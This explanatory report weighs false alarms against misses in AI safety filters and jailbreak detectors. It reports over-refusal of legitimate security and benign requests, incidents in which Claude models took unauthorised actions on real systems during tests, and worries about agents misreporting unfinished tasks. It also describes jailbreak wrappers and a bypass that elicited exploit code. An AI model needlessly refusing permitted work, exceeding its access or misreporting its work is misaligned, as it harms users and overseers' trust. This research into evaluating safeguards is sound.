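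The share of harmless prompts that a model flags can also vary widely between datasets. GPT-5.4 flagged 2.2% of those in BET, 4.4% of those the researchers wrapped themselves and 31.0% of those from WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak prompts may be harder, or more of their "harmless" labels may be debatable. Either way, a company that tested GPT-5.4 on only one of these datasets could conclude that it misjudges almost no wrapped harmless requests, or nearly a third of them.

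The researchers ran the jailbreak tests once and the plain-prompt tests five times. They assume that the jailbreak results would vary as little between runs as the plain-prompt results did, but concede that prompts near the borderline between harmful and harmless could make them less stable. They used only single messages, so they didn't test a template in one message followed by a question in the next. They also used no real traffic. Real users don't spread their harmless requests evenly over nine kinds of disguise, so the 14.2% figure doesn't estimate how often a general model would flag a real person's role-play.

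The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. Later models probably raise fewer false alarms if they follow the pattern within BELLS-O's model families.

### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models, and in five pairs the newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false-positive rate of 14.4%, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, with about the same detection rate. GPT-5.4's false-positive rate was about three points lower than GPT-5.2's, but its detection rate was also four points lower. Ministral 14B flagged a third as many harmless prompts as Ministral 3B, but it also caught fewer attacks.

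The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which caught 88.2% of attacks, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b caught 67.3%. The larger model also flagged more harmless prompts. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The smaller model often refused instead of answering 1 or 0 as instructed, and the researchers left those replies out. If they counted each refusal as a flag, the false-positive rates would be almost the same and the detection gap would shrink to about 11 points.

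Training a filter to catch disguised harmful requests can also make it flag more harmless ones. *Reflect-Guard* describes a filter that reasons about a prompt before classifying it. The filter missed 103 harmful prompts, compared with 291 for the model it was built from, but its false alarms rose from 34 to 142. All 108 additional false alarms were on harmless prompts that looked adversarial. Many of the harmful prompts it still missed were ones it had reasoned were educational.

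### The earlier picture

When Mariaccia and colleagues tested five specialised tools and six general models in January and February 2025, the general models did better than the specialised tools on plain requests as well as disguised ones. GPT-4 did best, catching about 87% of harmful prompts, whether disguised or plain, and flagging 1.5% of plain harmless ones. GPT-4 had also proposed the first labels for the plain prompts, which may have helped it a little.

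LLM Guard caught about 80% of disguised harmful prompts but fewer than 1% of plain ones. An earlier version of Prompt Guard caught about 55% of disguised prompts and 5% of plain ones. (The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow its breakdown of plain requests by type of harm.) Both tools are designed to detect only jailbreaks, but the researchers included them because a real service also receives plain harmful requests.

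Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse depends on general capability rather than specialised training. BELLS-O supports this for jailbreaks but not for plain requests, where the best specialised tools now do as well as the best general models. The change may partly reflect which tools the researchers chose, since the 2025 ranking did not include Qwen3Guard or several other classifiers that did well in BELLS-O.

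The 2025 study also measured how often models answered prompts they had correctly classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of them, and Mistral Large answered more than half. The researchers suggest having a model classify each prompt first and using the result to decide whether to answer. That would prevent some under-refusals but would also block requests the model could have safely answered in part.

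### Detecting the attempt

In all these tests, the question is whether a prompt is harmful. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, instead tested whether GPT-5 could tell that a user was attempting a jailbreak. They collected 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students tried to get past the safeguards of Minerva, an Italian model. From these they selected 91 in which the student had succeeded, leaving out attacks on the system itself, such as attempts to extract its hidden instructions. GPT-5 read only the student's messages and had to name the technique or answer "benign".

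GPT-5 identified 65.9% of the jailbreak attempts. When the researchers added their classification of jailbreak techniques to its instructions, this rose to 78.0%. With the classification, GPT-5 caught 13 attempts it had previously missed, but missed 2 it had previously caught. The other 76 results didn't change (58 caught and 18 missed). If the classification had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

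But the test contained no harmless conversations. A detector that answered "jailbreak" every time would have scored 100%, and the classification might have made GPT-5 more cautious with everyone. Giarrusso and colleagues consider needless blocks a less serious risk than missed attacks, which may be why they didn't measure them. The study does cover conversations, mostly in Italian and averaging about three attacking messages, whereas BELLS-O consists of single messages, mostly in English.

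GPT-5 was much worse at identifying how an attack worked. When asked to list the techniques in a conversation, it found 22% of the broad types without the researchers' classification and 26% with it. These labels are too incomplete for a company to rely on when logging jailbreaks by type.

### Filters that react to trigger words

*InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced the detector now called PIGuard, describes a way to find the words that set off false positives. It ranks every word by how common it is in harmless prompts and again by how common it is in attacks, and then compares the ranks:

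trigger score = rank in harmless prompts − rank in attacks

Suppose a word is the fifth most common in attacks but only the 900th in harmless prompts. Its score is 895, and a detector trained on those examples could easily learn to treat the word as a sign of attack. The researchers had language models write harmless sentences containing the highest-scoring words, and had other models check that they were harmless. These sentences form the NotInject test set, so any sentence a detector flags is a false positive.

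*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several moderation tools on NotInject. IBM's Granite flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word (2 of 113) and 10.62% of those with three (12 of 113). Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.54% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper presents, and ShieldGemma flagged nothing. Flagging nothing doesn't necessarily show good judgement, since the version of ShieldGemma in BELLS-O also missed more than four-fifths of plain harmful requests.

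The words around a trigger may matter too, so *CAPTURE* (2025) puts trigger words into harmless instructions for particular applications, such as a coding assistant or a film service. It uses some of these examples to test detectors and others to train one.

A filter designed not to react to trigger words can still flag harmless prompts because they are wrapped like jailbreaks. PIGuard, which has this design, flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in BELLS-O's prompt-injection tests but 58.5% of harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks. A developer who tested PIGuard only on NotInject would have missed this problem.

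### When the model itself refuses

Even if a harmless prompt gets past the filters, the model may refuse it. Researchers often measure this over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten prompts that look unsafe but aren't, like the question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports that its filter had a false-positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest.

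Tests of ordinary usefulness can miss the problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined defences for a model that generates text by a different method from most chatbots. Two existing defences caused the model to refuse fewer than 1% of standard science, mathematics and coding questions. But they raised its refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

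Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, searched automatically for harmless instructions that models refuse. Their software starts with one instruction and rewrites it in several ways, for example by adding alarming words or stronger emotion. It discards any version that a safety check considers harmful, combines parts of the best remaining ones, and repeats the process. Each instruction *x* gets a score based on *K* sample responses:

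score(*x*) = average over *K* responses of [log *p*(refusal) + (*λ* ÷ *T*) × log *p*(response)]

Here *T* is the length of the response, and *λ* sets the weight of the model's confidence in its wording in the score. The search therefore favours instructions that the model refuses confidently. One of the paper's examples of a harmless request that a model might refuse is for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode with flavour". The researchers found that the models focused on sensitive words and neglected the harmless context. They selected their 582 test instructions for causing refusals, so the refusal rates are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often users have harmless requests refused.

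*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. Models that were better at avoiding harmful images also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The product around a model also affected refusals. DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about individuals' privacy through OpenAI's developer interface and 88% through ChatGPT.

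*OVERT* excludes adversarial prompts. For most of its categories, Cheng and colleagues started from WildGuard's dataset and took only the plain harmless prompts. This was sensible because someone might use a disguised image prompt to produce something harmful. As a result, *OVERT* and XSTest both test how models respond to alarming wording, and a model could pass both and still refuse the ship's cook prompt.

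A few recent papers do test wrapped harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave such prompts from WildJailbreak to an 8-billion-parameter model, four times each, and the model refused 17.5% of the time. It refused about 9% of the prompts all four times, and those prompts account for roughly half of all the refusals. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, the model would have refused fewer than one in a thousand all four times. Resending one of these repeatedly refused prompts would probably not have helped the user.

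The paper uses the successful answers to train the model to comply. The method drops prompts that the model refused all four times, because they have no successful answers. These are the harmless prompts that the model misjudges most consistently.

Anthropic's own figures are much lower. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives refusal rates of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's benign requests about potentially sensitive topics. These rates and the 17.5% come from different models and prompts, so the difference doesn't show how much of the problem wrappers cause. A low refusal rate on benign requests also isn't evidence about wrapped ones unless the test included them.

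Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, describe mixed progress. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 had "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model". On cybersecurity coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, and expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses. Those classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

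An average over easy requests can also hide how a model handles difficult ones. One Anthropic system card lists separate sections for standard benign requests, "higher-difficulty" benign requests, and ambiguous contexts. Models would be easier to compare on wrapped harmless requests if those were also reported separately.

### The same flags under different labels

Waibl and colleagues themselves disguised 6,406 prompts, of which 5,507 contain a harmful request and 899 a harmless one. The table shows how much a tool's score can change when only the label on those 899 changes and every flag stays the same.

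| Label on the 899 harmless requests | Lakera Guard | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, as in BELLS-O** | 85.7% detected, 53.6% false positives | 83.4% detected, 4.4% false positives |
| **Left out, as in the 2025 BELLS score** | 85.7% detected | 83.4% detected |
| **Harmful because of the wrapper** | 81.2% detected | 72.3% detected |

GPT-5.4 is clearly the better filter in the first row, because it catches nearly as many harmful requests as Lakera Guard and raises far fewer false alarms. Lakera Guard is slightly ahead in the second row. It leads by nine points in the third, because every flag on a harmless request in a wrapper counts as a success there. Only other prompts, such as plain questions, can then produce false positives.

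These scores are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Some of Prompt Guard's "false positives" in BELLS-O are correct by Meta's definition, which disregards whether the request is harmful. The general models have the opposite disadvantage in the prompt-injection tests, because the researchers asked them about harm while the datasets label injections, including some that ask for almost nothing harmful. GPT-5.2 caught 36.5% of the injections in one dataset, which has many such prompts, and 96.0% in the other.

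Detection rates also depend on how a tool's verdicts are counted. Qwen3Guard's 94.9% detection rate on plain prompts treats "controversial" as harmful. Treating it as safe would lower the rate to 82.3%, because Qwen3Guard labeled about 139 of the 1,100 harmful prompts "controversial".

Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on wrapped prompts is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's separate safety classifiers stopped some exchanges before the model gave a verdict. Waibl and colleagues counted each stop as a flag, which gives a rate of 14.4%. Without the stopped exchanges, the rate is 3.5%. A company that uses Sonnet through Anthropic's service would experience the higher rate, since its harmless prompts would be blocked whether the model or the classifiers flagged them, but the lower rate better measures the model's own judgement.

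Some labels are also open to dispute. To build its set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) had a language model write role-plays based on an example. In that example, an admissions officer who faces severe consequences for failing to report on diversity asks how to identify applicants' race. A careful annotator might call that borderline. When two filters differ by only a few points on such prompts, one may score better because its decisions on borderline cases match the annotators' more often.

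## What does each mistake cost, and when is blocking justified?

A filter that stops more harmful prompts usually stops more harmless ones too. A company choosing or adjusting a filter has to decide how many harmless prompts it will block to stop more harmful ones.

### The blocking threshold

Suppose a filter estimates that a prompt has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *C*_miss be the cost of letting a harmful prompt through, and *C*_false the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is a mistake only if the prompt is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Letting the prompt through has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

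*p* × *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*_false

which rearranges to:

*p* > *C*_false ÷ (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If missing a harmful prompt is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, to 0.1%. So it can make sense to block a prompt that is almost certainly harmless. If a company blocks prompts with a 1% chance of being harmful, it should expect to be wrong about 99 of every 100 users who send them, so it has good reason not to treat the block as an accusation.

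The formula needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about a tenth of the prompts that a filter rates at 10% should be harmful. Many filters return only a yes or a no, so a company using one has to estimate the probability from the filter's error rates and the share of the company's traffic that is harmful.

### Two filters on the same traffic

Waibl and colleagues measured a detection rate of 86.4% and a false positive rate of 12.5% for GPT-5.4, and rates of 95.3% and 81.9% for Lakera Guard. At those rates, in a hypothetical set of 10,000 wrapped prompts, 2,000 of them harmful, GPT-5.4 would catch 1,728 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag 1,000 of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard would catch 1,906 and wrongly flag 6,552.

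Lakera Guard catches 178 more harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 but raises 5,552 more false alarms, about 31 for each extra catch. It is worth using instead of GPT-5.4 only if missing a harmful prompt does more than 31 times as much harm as a false alarm.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that a fifth of the prompts are harmful. If the harmful share is *s*, then:

extra false flags per extra catch = (0.819 − 0.125) ÷ (0.953 − 0.864) × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

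| Harmful share of 10,000 wrapped prompts | Extra harmful prompts caught | Extra false flags | False flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 445 | 3,470 | 8 |
| **20%** | 178 | 5,552 | 31 |
| **5%** | about 45 | 6,593 | 148 |
| **1%** | about 9 | 6,871 | 772 |
| **0.1%** | about 1 | 6,933 | 7,790 |

Companies rarely know which row applies to them. They can count flagged prompts, but nobody has counted the harmful prompts that got through. If a tool flags too many harmless prompts, the count also overstates how much of the traffic is harmful.

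Even a company that is very afraid of misses should hesitate to use Lakera Guard. In the 20% example, blocking all 10,000 prompts is better than using Lakera Guard if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrong flag. If a miss is less than 31 times as bad, GPT-5.4 is better than Lakera Guard. Lakera Guard is therefore never the best of the three options, whatever share of prompts is harmful. It lets through so few harmless prompts that 94 of the 1,542 prompts it passes (6.1%) are harmful, compared with 272 of the 7,272 that GPT-5.4 passes (3.7%).

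This applies to Lakera Guard at its default setting, and only to jailbreaks. On prompt injection, Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of attacks with 14.4% false positives, while no general model detected more than 69.2%.

### What a wrong block costs

The most detailed evidence comes from computer security. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or watered-down help as a refusal. The rate was zero for reading logs, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing a system's weak points before attackers can use them.

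The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned having permission, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded those prompts to remove such claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreaks, in which case a true statement about the user had the same effect as a wrapper.

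A refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm the refusals cause. A student can rephrase the question or do the task by hand. Campbell and colleagues are more worried about autonomous agents, which may be unable to do either and could leave a machine exposed while reporting that the task is complete.

Security professionals made similar complaints about Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads an offensive research team at IBM, as saying that the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, reported that a request to write secure code set off the safeguards.

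Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US read this as a false-positive rate and reported seeing far more blocks on legitimate security prompts. But the figure counts every trigger, right or wrong, and averages over all users. Most of them presumably never ask about security, so a security professional could be blocked much more often than average.

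According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the blocks also prevented several independent organisations from fully testing Fable 5, because the service refused some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers therefore had less outside evidence about what they were paying for.

Anthropic accepted wrong blocks on a larger scale in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. An August update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now see far fewer blocks, and clinicians should get more help. Anthropic still blocks requests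 in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use the model for their work.

Blocks could greatly hinder those researchers. Anthropic's example of useful but alarming research is the development of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists created by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter triggered by mentions of venom would have interfered with that work. But nobody has measured how much research the blocks have delayed, if any.

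Most blocked Fable 5 users still get an answer, because the service passes the request to an Opus model. This makes a wrong block much less harmful for someone asking about a rash, since the weaker model can probably answer just as well. It helps less when only the stronger model could have solved the problem.

There is less evidence about writers, apart from the author with the gory scene in Grosse and Ebert's survey. A novelist can still write such a scene unaided, so a single refusal probably does little harm, but a tool that refuses every dark chapter is not much use to a crime writer.

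Some users are also charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for a request that its biology classifier blocks before the model has produced any text, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, because it charges only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so a block may be due to something the user never typed. In several of these situations Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again, which is much like what the user who changed "kill" to "end" did.

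### What a missed prompt costs

The harm from a miss is harder to establish, because any harm happens outside the service and often without the company's knowledge. The bypass that led to the export controls on Fable 5 is one case with a public record. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. By this account, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the bypass, though Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion.

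Missing the bypass still hurt ordinary users, even though the bypass may have endangered nobody. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everybody on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

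Other incidents suggest how bad a miss could be. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, so nobody had bypassed them. The incidents are evidence of what such models can do without safeguards, but not of how often a successful jailbreak leads to an attack.

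For biology, the evidence is a forecast by Anthropic, which assessed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere. If that is right, a miss is much more serious than in the Amazon case, where people could get the same help from half a dozen models.

The harm from answering a request is only what the answer adds to what the person could have done anyway. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use tools with no safety training, while defenders who work for cautious organisations can't. Where those tools are good enough, blocking a request stops few attackers but many defenders.

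### Biological weapons and rude jokes

A person who gets a rude joke past a filter asked for the joke, and the damage rarely goes beyond bad taste. Suppose letting it through is half as bad as refusing someone a harmless joke. The filter should then block a joke only when the probability that it is harmful is above 67%.

With biological weapons, the possible harm is enormous, but the chance that any single missed prompt leads to it is tiny. Suppose one miss in ten million contributes to a disaster as bad as a hundred billion wrong blocks. A miss then does as much expected harm as 10,000 wrong blocks, and the threshold for blocking is about 0.01%. If the odds are one in a billion, the expected harm falls to 100 wrong blocks and the threshold rises to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. People who agree on how bad an attack would be can therefore still disagree a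 hundredfold about how many biology students' prompts to block wrongly in order to prevent one miss.

The ratio also varies within a subject. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It tries to block all help with things like ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, which would benefit attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks exploit development and penetration testing, although professionals do both every day, because it can't yet confirm who is asking. It allows many low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them. It means to allow the last group, which includes debugging, log analysis and reverse engineering of malware. The 2024 models in the student competition refused about a third of requests for malware analysis, which is very similar work.

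Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In terms of the formula, it set a low threshold because it thought misses would do a lot of harm. In the August biology update, Anthropic instead rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it to tell benign requests from dangerous ones more accurately, which reduces wrong blocks without requiring the company to accept more risk.

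Anthropic and its partners have also drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with each level meant to be several times worse than the one below. A jailbreak's score depends on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. If each level were five times as bad as the last, and missing a level 1 jailbreak were as bad as ten wrong blocks, the blocking threshold would fall from 9% at level 1 to 0.08% at level 4.

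The harm from failing to block a jailbreak can change over time. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when the flaw became public and no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A blocking threshold that was right when a model came out can therefore become too strict.

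Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that developers should explicitly weigh offensive risk against defensive benefit. They assess each request on five features, which supply most of the formula's inputs. The harm from a miss is affected by how much the answer contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is and how technically complex the work is. The benefit to defenders affects the harm from a wrong block, and how often legitimate users ask for such help affects the probability. They judge the technical content of a request, not what users say about themselves, so their assessment follows the request rule.

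Mariaccia and colleagues take the simpler view that, when the stakes are high, letting a harmful prompt through is worse than "an occasional false alarm". That is hard to dispute for a single prompt, but false alarms are not occasional with a tool that flags four-fifths of harmless wrapped prompts.

The company that sets the blocking threshold bears only part of the harm from either mistake. When it wrongly blocks a prompt, the user loses an answer and the company loses some customers. When it misses a prompt it should have blocked, a stranger may suffer and the company risks a scandal or a government order. After June 2026, an AI company could reasonably fear a harmless but embarrassing bypass more than its users should.

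### Refusals and computing costs in practice

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which focus on weapons, are the best-documented example of a low threshold in a real service. Sharma and colleagues reported that the 2025 version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal per 260 queries, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier prototype refused far more queries because the team had prioritized robustness.

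Anthropic tested the 2026 version on a month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording which ones it would have refused but not acting on the result. It would have refused 0.05% of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at about 1% and says refusals fell by 87%.

The drop is smaller in a like-for-like comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also gives a refusal rate of 0.073% for Anthropic's own reconstruction of the older design, and the new system's rate is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed many times more computation. The reduction in computation is less open to doubt, since the final system needs only 3.5% of the extra computation that the older design did.

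Much of the compute saving comes from screening all traffic with a probe that uses little compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the stronger classifier, and fewer than 1% of those ended in a refusal.

The paper defines the 0.05% as a share of all queries, so it includes any correct refusals. That is 500 out of every million queries. If ten of those 500 were real attempts to get help with a weapon (another invented number), the system would block 49 harmless queries for each attempt it stopped. That ratio easily justifies blocking if one miss is as bad as 10,000 wrong blocks, but it clearly wouldn't justify blocking rude jokes.

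The rate is low partly because most people don't ask Claude about anything resembling a weapon, so we can't infer much from it about chemistry students. It also can't be compared with BELLS-O's false-positive rates, which come from prompts that all look like jailbreaks, or with Fable 5's figure of under 5%, which counts whole sessions and covers more subjects.

Computing is often a small expense for companies that add their own filter. Waibl and colleagues paid 6.4 cents to check 1,000 plain prompts with gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3Guard cost 12.9 cents processing the prompts one at a time and 0.4 cents in batches. For detecting jailbreaks, the closed models from leading companies cost ten to a hundred times as much as the alternatives. Even at those prices, wrongly blocking a customer could easily cost a business more than the check.

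Model makers keep adjusting their safeguards, which can disrupt businesses that rely on them. On the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Kelly notes that Anthropic reduced the number of interventions in Fable 5.1 after customers complained, while OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new Astra model "may occasionally flag legitimate activity". Businesses that had built their work around the old settings had no control over either change. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current version, Fable 5.2, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but approved organisations can apply for a version without some of them.

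### Responses short of a block

So far the choice has been between blocking a prompt and answering it in full, but a company has other options, and each needs its own threshold. A stricter response is worth choosing over a milder one when:

*p* > extra cost to a harmless user ÷ (extra cost to a harmless user + extra harm prevented)

The table applies this to six responses, using made-up numbers. A miss causes 100 units of harm. Warning or suspending a user can prevent more than that, because it may also stop later prompts.

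| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Harm prevented if the prompt is harmful | Best choice when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer and log** | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| **Ask a question first** | 1 | 30 | 3.5% |
| **Answer only the safe part** | 4 | 90 | 4.8% |
| **Block** | 10 | 100 | 37.5% |
| **Block and warn the user** | 30 | 120 | 50% |
| **Suspend the account** | 500 | 300 | 72% |

If the model can't answer only the safe part, blocking becomes the best choice at about 11%. Adding that option raises the threshold to 37.5%, and this effect matters more than the numbers themselves. A model that is good at partial answers has much less reason to refuse.

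OpenAI designed its safe-completion training to produce such answers. Yuan and colleagues taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reviewers then compared it with an otherwise identical model trained to refuse. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model more helpful in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

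The training also seems to make the remaining mistakes less serious, so a miss does less harm. On a set of 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, but mistakes were also less serious in the controlled comparison on ordinary traffic. However, the new training led to slightly more unsafe answers on openly malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

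A company can also make the refusal itself less harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This is particularly important for the person in distress, because the blocking formula counts a correct block as harmless, but a bare refusal would leave that person without help.

An honest user can answer a clarifying question in a few seconds. Asking works well when a request is unclear, but badly when the user is prepared to lie. It also works only if the model gives an honest answer some weight, which the models in the student competition apparently didn't. An autonomous agent may also have nobody to ask.

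Blocking only the output leaves the harm each mistake does much the same, but it lets the filter estimate the chance of harm more accurately. A filter that reads the ship's cook prompt might put that chance at 20%. Once the model has produced a boiling time, the chance that this text will help anyone do harm is practically zero. The drawback is that the model has to generate text before the filter can check it. If Anthropic's classifiers stop an answer partway through, the user pays for the part that had already appeared.

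Logging is an established part of Anthropic's approach. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a system that decides whether to allow, monitor or block each cybersecurity prompt. But somebody has to store the logs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, with no way to opt out, and some independent testers withheld their private test questions for this reason. The table's cost of 0.1 for logging may be right for a person asking about eggs, but it is much too low for a law firm. If it were 2, asking the user a question would have a lower cost than logging and be more effective.

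Before warning or suspending a user, the company needs to estimate a different probability, the chance that the user will cause harm in future. A single prompt is weak evidence of that. Blocking the curious copier's request for a drug recipe is justified, but suspending the copier would prevent very little harm, because they never planned to make the drug.

Repeated flags are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. On Waibl and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.4 is about seven times as likely to flag a harmful wrapped prompt as a harmless one, so three independent flags would multiply the odds of harm by about 330. But if a user sends three versions of the ship's cook prompt, the filter probably reacts to the cook each time, so the second and third flags add almost no evidence. A rule that suspended accounts after three flags would treat that user the same as someone who had asked for three different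 kinds of dangerous help.

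## What rules apply to people who write such prompts to test a system?

Someone hired to test whether role-play weakens a chatbot's safeguards might send the same three ship's cook prompts as a user who just likes sea cooks. Only the tester has a signed agreement with the company, but the agreement isn't in the text, so a moderation tool can't take it into account.

This matters more when the underlying request is risky. A bank's security team might ask a model for code that breaks into the bank's own payment system so that the team can fix the weakness, but a thief could send the same prompt. OpenAI requires members of its security programme to accept a Cyber Abuse Policy, under which dual-use work counts as abuse if someone does it "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Nobody can tell from a prompt alone whether its writer is authorized, even if the writer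 claims permission, since a thief can make the same claim.

A company can check the sender instead of the text, which changes the probability of harm in the blocking formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of strangers who ask for working attack code mean harm, compared with 0.5% of people whose identity and job the company has checked, and that answering a harmful request is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The company should then block requests when the probability of harm is above about 2%, so it should block the strangers and answer the others, even though their prompts are identical. Checks also deter misuse, because people who have shown a passport know that the company can identify them.

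### Whose permission counts

A tester may need permission from both the tested system's owner and Anthropic. Anthropic's exception for authorised security research also covers work within a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report them. But this exception is in the usage policy's section on attacks on computers and networks. The ban on jailbreaking is in another section, and only Anthropic can authorise an exception to it.

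The bank's written consent therefore lets its staff ask Claude for help attacking the bank's server. If Claude refuses, the consent doesn't let them invent a story to get past the refusal, because the bank doesn't own Claude's guardrails and can't waive them. A bank that wants someone to jailbreak its own Claude-based customer chatbot would be wise to ask Anthropic for permission too.

### Verified access for security work

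Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that loosen safeguards for people they have checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Defense Access** | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| **Anthropic, Red Team Access** | Organisations only; up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
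| **Anthropic, Specialized Access** | Organisations only; up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| **OpenAI, Daybreak Blue** | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Incident response, malware analysis, code review |
| **OpenAI, Daybreak Red** | Organisations only | Advanced authorised assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

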